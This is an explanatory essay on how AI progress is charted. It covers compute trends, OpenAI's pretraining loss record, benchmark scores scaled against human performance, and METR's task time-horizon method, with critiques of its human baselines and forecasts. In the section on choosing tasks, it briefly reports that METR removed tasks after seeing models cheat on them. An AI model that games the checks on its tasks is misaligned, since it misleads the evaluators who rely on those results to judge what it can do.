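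Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which seriously undermines the habit of reading compute as capability. A model with the best algorithms might not qualify as "frontier" under Epoch's rule, which includes only the top ten models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act also relies on compute, placing extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the chart misses much of the compute used for research because it counts only the final training run, not the experiments that produced the better algorithms.

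### The loss record

The second disclosure came from OpenAI. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers score it on text it has not seen. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to that power, so loss and "log-perplexity" are the same thing. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

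METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to the figures OpenAI published, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

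The record shows a step, a long plateau and then a steep fall, so its early part is not much of a trend. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line drops in the whole period before the bend. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. "Seven times faster" therefore compares the steep fall with an average taken mostly over the plateau. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year, which lies between the two fitted rates.

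In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributed that shape to OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, by this account, OpenAI put two years of accumulated research into one model and then used the spare compute it had built up. If so, the bend shows one company catching up, and the rate should fall again once it has. This is a serious alternative to a lasting acceleration, and the next few models should help to decide between the two explanations. Those models will also be the first fair test of the new slope, because METR chose where to place the bend after seeing the data.

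The measurement also has problems. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are and part of the plateau would be spurious. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole shape is an artefact, and a fall as large as the one in 2026 is hard to explain that way.

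METR's analysis supports the same conclusion about the compute chart as Kaplan's statement. Progress in pretraining stalled for years and then jumped, and a smooth line of rising compute shows neither the stall nor the jump. The analysis also strengthens the case that something sped up in 2026, at least at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about what models can do, because broader indicators of capability did not show a matching speedup.

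Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. According to a METR note of 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the mismatch may also arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, while loss scores one prediction at a time.

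Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At METR's recent rate, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months. But people linked 0.76 to mathematics after the fact, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecast of "transformative capabilities" is also too vague to be clearly proved wrong.

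Pachocki published the line, which he does not present as unstoppable, so that developers could agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Chip makers similarly used a trend as a target, but Pachocki's purpose is to slow down. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss alone, because developers could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Their models would then keep improving below the limit, as the three Sonnets did.

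## Benchmark scores plotted against human performance

Few people outside AI laboratories follow training compute or loss. Newspapers and policy reports usually print a chart of test scores instead. Each curve shows the best score so far on one benchmark and climbs towards a horizontal line marking human performance. The curves for recent benchmarks climb much faster than those for older ones.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew the best-known chart of this kind in *Dynabench* to argue that benchmarks were losing their usefulness. Their main example was GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks that its makers had thought beyond the methods of the day. GLUE was saturated within a year, meaning that systems scored so high that it no longer separated them. Kiela and colleagues warned that models with superhuman scores still failed simple examples, and they offered a website where people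 write questions to fool the best current model and other people check that the questions are fair. The best models could score above 90 per cent on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On the later rounds of questions written to fool such models, they could not get past 50 per cent, while guessing among the three possible answers would earn about 33.

In 2023 Kiela and three colleagues published an update, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. They reported that scientists and journals had been using the original figure as a quick way to show that progress was accelerating, although its makers had meant it to criticize the tests.

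### How the scaling works

Benchmarks use different units, so the makers rescale each one. If s is a system's score, h the human score and s₀ the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the plotted value is

(s − h) / (h − s₀)

At the start, s equals s₀ and the value is −1. When s reaches h, the value is 0. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

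Suppose skilled people score 90 on two benchmarks. Test A involves judging whether a film review is favourable, and test B involves writing a working repair for a piece of software.

| Years since release | Score on A | Plotted value of A | Score on B | Plotted value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| 2 | 85 | −0.5 | 50 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The two lines coincide up to the human mark, even though systems gained 10 points on A and 80 on B. At the start, systems judged reviews (A) nearly as well as people did but could hardly repair software (B). The lines separate above the human mark for an equally arbitrary reason. A perfect score is plotted at +1 on A and only +0.125 on B, so machines seem to far surpass people on one test and barely beat them on the other, although they beat people by ten points on both.

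Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) uses the same scaling, with −100 in place of −1, for twelve benchmarks and data from 1998 to 2023. It also labels each benchmark with an ability instead of its name. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, becomes "Math problem-solving", and HellaSwag, in which systems pick the likeliest continuation of a scene, becomes "Predictive reasoning". The site publishes this mapping, but people who see only the chart will think each line shows a general ability, when the data come from one test of it.

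The newest edition of the chart, in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), plots eleven benchmarks up to 2025. It scales them differently, as a percentage of the human score, or 100 × s/h. On this scale test A starts at 89 and test B at 11, so the difference between them is visible again. But the scale does not account for guessing. Someone who guesses on a test with two equally common answers scores 50, which is 56 per cent of human performance if people score 90.

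A model's percentage of human performance also depends heavily on the human score used as the baseline. Stanford HAI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public software projects, models went from about 60 per cent of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent in 2025. Later in the same chapter, it reports that the best model in February 2026 repaired 76.8 per cent of the faults. Both figures can be right only if the human baseline is well below a full score. Programmers originally repaired every one of these faults, so a baseline of 100 per cent would be just as defensible, and it would put that model at 77 per cent of human performance.

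### Whose performance the human mark shows

Suppose that professional programmers score 90 on test B and students score 50. If the record AI score starts at 10 and rises by 20 points a year, it matches the students after two years and the professionals after four. The chart maker's choice of comparison group therefore changes the date at which AI reaches "human level" by two years, even though the AI scores are the same.

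On ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, the usual figure for human error is 5.1 per cent. It comes from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who had practised on 100, got 12 per cent wrong. The winner of the 2013 contest beat the second person, but no system beat the first until 2015.

The human mark also represents different kinds of people on different benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, Stanford HAI compares models with expert validators, who scored 81.2 per cent. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with diagrams and tables, it compares them with the best human expert, who scored 88.6 per cent. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, experts scored only 53.7 per cent with a fifteen-minute limit. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes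 that people without special skills mostly take the tests that people find easy, while experts take others. The horizontal line is therefore an aggregate too, although it looks like the only fixed thing on the chart.

This objection weakens as progress speeds up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that specialists wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from under 10 per cent to 38.3 per cent in a year. At roughly 30 points a year, changing the human score by 10 points changes the date when AI matches it by only about four months.

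### Which tests get a line

A benchmark needs a human score and several years of results to appear on a chart like this, and many have too few results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and image benchmarks across 947 tasks, taken from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of results. Only 51 per cent of them had results from three or more dates.

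Ott and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves for the 654 benchmarks that had at least five results over at least a year. Some benchmarks had several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. An algorithm that groups similar curves put 460 in a group that grew steadily, 378 in one that rose early and then stopped, and 241 in one that stayed flat before a sudden jump. Fewer than half showed the steady climb that people expect from a trend chart.

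A curve may stop early because systems reached the maximum score, because methods stopped improving or because researchers lost interest. The grouping does not distinguish these cases because the study scaled every curve between its own lowest and highest results, so a test on which progress stopped at 60 per cent looks as complete as one on which it reached 99.

Papers With Code also missed many results. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 of the roughly 7,600 papers connected with 20 of its datasets, found new records in 14, and estimated that the collection held about a third of all record results. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be from about 20 to 60 per cent.

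Researchers also concentrate on the same few tests. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used the same collection to measure this in 133 research communities, such as those working on face recognition or sentiment analysis, between 2015 and 2020. It used the Gini coefficient, a measure economists apply to income inequality, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use a single one. By 2020 the median community had reached 0.60, which is the value five datasets would give if they had 56, 22, 11, 8 and 3 per cent of the uses.

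After allowing for each community's size and age, Koch and colleagues found that concentration in dataset use had risen by about 0.11 in five years, though less in language research. More than half of the 43,140 uses they recorded were of datasets from twelve institutions.

A few universities and companies decide what most of the lines on these charts measure. There are good reasons for some of this, since large datasets are expensive to make and results are comparable only if people share tests. Ott and colleagues mention an earlier study in which they compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI. The clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administration, which no benchmark covered.

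The chart makers add difficult tests. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* lists eight benchmarks from the AI Index's 2025 edition. The chart in the 2026 edition has three more, and models were still below human performance on two of them. But the same chapter describes tests with much larger gaps that the chart leaves out. In March 2026, the best model correctly read about half of the analogue clocks in ClockBench, while people read about 90 per cent. ClockBench was only a year old, which is a fair reason to leave it out of a trend chart.

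Video-MMMU, which tests what a viewer learns from an educational video, is a less clear case. People score 74.4 per cent and the best listed model scores 66, but that model is a small one from 2025. None of the leading models of 2026 is listed, so the gap may only mean that nobody had tested them.

Contextual AI also did not plot Kiela's own harder tests, though it wrote in 2023 that they remained far from solved. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no reported human score for most of the Dynabench tasks, and a line cannot be scaled without one. EFF, a digital rights group, collected a wider set of problems and measures from across the field in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), but stopped updating it that year.

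Leaving out unsolved tests makes progress seem to accelerate, because a recent test can appear on the chart only if systems solved it quickly. Kurzweil's chart of mass use had the same bias. To avoid it, a chart maker could pick a year and plot every benchmark published that year with a human score, including those that no system has solved.

Benchmark makers often discard questions that current models can answer, which can also steepen the start of a trend line. Suppose two models each answer half of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the makers keep only the questions the first model got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores about 50%, though both did equally well on the full pool. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but some of the first jump on such a test comes from how the questions were chosen, not from improvement.

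### What benchmarks did to the field

Benchmarks also changed what researchers worked on. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced this through archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published at fourteen leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

For decades the American military's research agency, DARPA, had paid for AI research without an agreed way to judge it. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe unfamiliar recordings. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Supporters of statistical systems and supporters of hand-written rules had argued for years without settling which worked better. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one, and the next year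 it won easily.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians would have locked the test data away, but researchers put them online for everyone to reuse, which should have made the scores worthless. The fact that benchmarks worked anyway is a strong point in their favour.

Koch and Peterson think this success later harmed the field. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, to show which method learned more from less data. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots. After 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while the number on older rival methods stayed level, so the older methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method.

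Paper counts cannot prove that benchmarks caused the rival methods to fade. Those methods may have worked less well, and Koch and Peterson also credit graphics processors, large datasets and technology companies' money. Still, their history shows that accuracy became the vertical axis because a funder wanted a number it could check. Researchers then worked on methods that scored well on it. Different methods might have led on a chart of accuracy per training example, just as different bicycles would have led on a chart of safety.

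### One name for many systems

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence", which groups the systems on the chart, has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would make a varied list of projects attractive to a funder, and people now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate or match faces. The shared name suggests a single thing that learns flexibly, but in Bender's view "these are all separate systems", each built for its purpose.

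The older lines track separate systems with narrow skills. The programs that read handwritten digits in 1998 could not transcribe speech, and the speech recognisers could not label a photograph. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that one system's skill with language and another's with vision do not add up to a machine that can do a job requiring both. Even the language models of 2018 and 2019 usually needed separate tuning for each benchmark, on examples that came with it. Contextual AI dates the change to GPT-3, after which researchers began testing models with only a few examples or none. The new lines were slightly less steep as a result.

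By early 2026 a single model could take nearly all the tests. Stanford HAI's chapter includes these results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, under slightly different settings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many academic subjects | 89.1 |
| MMMU | college questions with diagrams and tables | 83.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing faults in software | 75.6 |
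| ARC-AGI-2 | working out the rules of abstract puzzles | 69.2 |
| ClockBench | reading analogue clocks | 8.9 |

Bender's claim that the systems are all separate is wrong for these five scores. In the recent part of the chart, "AI" mostly means a few general models, several of which do well on most of the tests. Bender would reply that a variety of tests is a poor substitute for general ability, and the last row supports that, because nobody who knew only the first four scores would have guessed the fifth.

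The objection also still applies to the chart as a whole, because its lines run from programs that could do one thing to models that can do many, much as Stine's speed curve ran from the horse to the rocket. Specialised systems still do some of the work on Bender's list, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

General models also make the lines less independent as evidence. When different teams built a different system for each test, eleven rising lines were something like eleven separate results. Now one new model can raise most of them at once, so they are closer to one result measured eleven times. Statistical pooling of benchmarks tries to handle this problem. The chart also leaves out what may be the largest change of the period, which is that systems went from doing one of these tasks to doing almost all of them. Over the same years, its ImageNet line has been nearly flat because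 systems reached the human mark long ago.

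## METR's time-horizon chart

A benchmark chart shows human performance only as a horizontal line, and the date when AI crosses it depends on who took the test. The vertical axis of METR's chart instead shows how long a skilled person needs to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, introduced the chart. The paper estimated the time horizon of leading models since 2019, meaning the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons had grown from a second or two to about an hour, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

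### How a model gets its horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to about 30 hours. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a function to a specification. Each task comes with a program that marks the result as a pass or fail.

METR then times people doing the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that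 METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks. For those, it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to that model's passes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

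For a task of length h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. Solving for t gives the length of task at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 240 minutes and β = 1 has an 80 per cent horizon of 60 minutes, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 when p is 0.8. Other values of β give very different horizons.

| β | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
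|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 | 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |

All three imaginary models would get the same dot on METR's main chart, although nobody would trust them with the same work. In the 2025 paper, 80 per cent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks in each length band, and if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

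A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

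Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. METR doesn't use the release date to estimate a horizon, so nothing in the curve-fitting makes later models score higher.

### A ruler that kept changing

The March 2025 paper estimated the doubling time at about seven months. It also said that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported that.

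In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It then remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
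| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The old and new fits since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old figures for models from before 2023. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, so the recent line became steeper even though no new model was added. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

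The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with six of the 14. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

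By then the strongest models could do most of the suite. When a model passes most tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest task in the suite, and small choices in the fitting change the estimate a lot. In March 2026 METR corrected one such choice, a penalty on large values of β, the slope of the fitted curve. The penalty had flattened every curve slightly, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models. Removing it cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

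Alexander Barry, writing for METR that month, tried other changes on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model with a horizon of 12 hours. When Barry altered its record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without failures on easy tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

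In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added no more models until November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

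Faisal also writes that the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes the same error. The original figure was seven months. The four-month figure comes from later fits to recent models, and people now remember it instead of the first forecast, much as they remember 18 months instead of Moore's own figures.

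### One number for unlike tasks

A model's time horizon depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reported that the same method gave similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve seeing and operating a computer screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

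A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings. If screen work improved as fast as software work, it would lag by three to four years at one doubling every seven months, or by about two years at one every four months. That lag matters much more than the headline number to a company that wants an AI to fill in forms on old office software.

This objection is less serious for the slope. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. *WeirdML time horizons*, a post that applied the method to a separate set of machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of about five months. But it used language models' guesses of how long people would take, and its author warned against trusting the absolute values. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the chart, replied on Transformer that these other benchmarks share the same faults, since many rely on guessed times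 and AI companies train heavily for all of them. It is therefore reasonable to treat the agreement as weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be.

In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed, so a time horizon has little meaning. METR found this for questions about videos. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. Kwa wrote that the reason was still unknown.

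Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same weakness in METR's own suite. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, relating that difficulty to human time. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. This was roughly right over most of the range, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were scarcely harder for AI than three-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the chart.

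One likely reason is that people spent much of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's researchers watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that this took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, so a ten-minute task could contain only three minutes of difficult work.

The flat stretch mostly affects models of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates nearly match METR's, and they say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Growth also stayed fast after models had passed 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't have produced the acceleration. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay steady beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered, and the November tasks extend into that range.

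Under METR's formula, if models' ability rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Exponential growth in hours therefore corresponds to steady growth in ability. Hours are a reasonable unit because employers pay for them, but Kwa cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an AI can take over.

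### Which models and which tasks

METR fits its line through the models that set a record when they came out. The first version had 17 such models out of 33. The second had 11 out of 14, because it mostly left out models that had been far behind the leaders. METR tells readers not to treat its list as complete, since the tests take at least a week or two to run and METR prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of AI acting on its own. After the May update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon.

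Releasing more models of unchanged ability can raise a frontier line, but not by enough to explain the growth on METR's chart. The error bars reach about a factor of two in each direction, while the horizon grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-2 and the models of early 2025. The choice of models matters more for short-run claims, such as whether progress sped up between two releases. Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

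The choice of tasks is more troubling. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. The makers choose tasks before they know the results, so this isn't quite hindsight selection, but if they guess well, the effect is similar. The suite leaves out week-long jobs that look hopeless for AI and includes those that look nearly possible, so the horizon is longer than it would be for a fair sample of week-long jobs. Each new set of tasks built this way also makes it easier for the trend line to continue. One remedy would be to draw tasks at random from the work that some group of professionals did last year, including work that no machine seems close to doing.

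METR used hindsight when it removed tasks that were easy to cheat on, because it had seen models cheat on some of them. Leaving them in would have been worse, but someone could use hindsight in the same way to skew a trend by repairing only the tasks that made models look bad. METR published both sets of results, so readers can compare them.

### Whose hours

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI news site Transformer, Witkin concluded that the chart "cannot be saved". He mainly criticized the human completion times. Most came from HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks. METR recruited the people who did these tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and ended up with about three successful times per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest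 person on each task got the speed bonus.

Witkin's best evidence comes from METR itself, which found that the engineers who maintained a piece of software fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than hired professionals did. METR says openly that a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. But "tasks that take humans five hours" sounds like it describes people who know their jobs.

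METR has a good defense of the slope, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time. Witkin replied that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist might save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one, in which case correct times would make the line shallower.

If GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds in 2019 and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours in early 2026, the horizon doubled about 14.4 times, or once every 5.8 months. Suppose the short times are right but specialists would need only a fifth of the recorded time for the long tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be 2.4 hours, and the doubling time would be 7 months. Measured from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the same correction lengthens the doubling time from about 4.5 months to about 6.5. A fivefold error in the long-task times would therefore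 change the long trend only modestly, but it would remove most of the apparent acceleration since 2023.

Kwa accepts a version of this. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so errors related to length shouldn't change the long-run slope much. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, had pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

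Witkin also objected that METR's error bars leave out uncertainty in the human times, because METR resampled tasks and attempts but treated each task's length as exact. That was true, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, has since included this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifts them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks that some people failed take longer than the successful times suggest. This last result goes against Witkin's view that the recorded times are too long.

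ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had taken the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

Witkin also complained that about a third of the HCAST task families he could check had public solutions, which models may have memorised. Barry tested a narrower version of this concern by dropping the 15 per cent or so of tasks that METR had made public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of long research tasks that the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Even if memorisation played no part, the estimate depended heavily on those few tasks.

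### The forecast meets later models

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so the models that came afterwards provide an out-of-sample test.

The cleanest comparison uses the original tasks, which METR had settled on before the new models existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on them. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from there, it would have reached about two and a half hours by late November. Claude Opus 4.5, released then, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly twice the forecast. But its error bars ran from under two hours to over 20, so this result alone couldn't rule out the 196-day trend.

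The table carries three of METR's fitted rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the revised tasks, which was one hour.

| Doubling time | Horizon by early February 2026 | Horizon by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (fit since 2019) | 3.4 hours | 9 hours |
| 131 days (fit since 2023) | 6.2 hours | 29 hours |
| 89 days (fit since 2024) | 15 hours | 139 hours |
| Reported | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

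The original seven-month line was too low by a factor of about 3.5 in February and more than 4 in November. The November comparison is looser because it uses new tasks with mostly estimated human times, and because the model was released some time before METR's report and should be compared with a lower forecast. Still, 40 hours is above the line for any plausible release date.

February's gap is also hard to explain away. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, Barry's alternative curves lower it by up to 35 per cent, and correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by about 30 per cent. All three in full would bring it down to 3.3 hours, almost exactly the old forecast. But they probably overlap, since each partly corrects for the same few long tasks, and no two of them are enough to close the gap.

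People who relied on the newest and steepest fit erred in the other direction, because its 89-day doubling time implied a horizon more than three times as long as the one reported in November. *METR time horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share so quickly. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months, is a little longer than 89 days, but not by enough to show that this slowdown has happened.

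Individual forecasters erred in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had once seemed plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by then. GPT-5's was little more than two. By early 2026, a METR researcher had written *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, after Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The researcher no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Kwa's January note had still cited a doubling every six or seven months, and a horizon of one working month by 2030, as the paper's most important numbers. Starting from 40 hours and growing at the November rate, the horizon would reach one working month in mid-2027.

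This record is strong evidence against the suspicion that METR found a trend by choosing its measure after the fact. The trend steepened when new data arrived, and a reader who dismissed it in March 2025 would have been further from the truth than one who believed it.

The test can't show how long the trend will last. METR prefers an exponential to an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four reasonable models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's blog post about the 2025 paper said that extrapolating the trend "predicts" that in under a decade AI agents will be able to do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks. That sentence doesn't mention that somebody must keep paying for the training.

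Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from METR's line about what to do. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Nguyen and Fithian credit the same chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, which won the support of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Unlike the chip industry's roadmap, which gave companies a target they all wanted to meet, METR's line has also given people a reason to try to stop the trend from continuing.

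### Work that a program cannot mark

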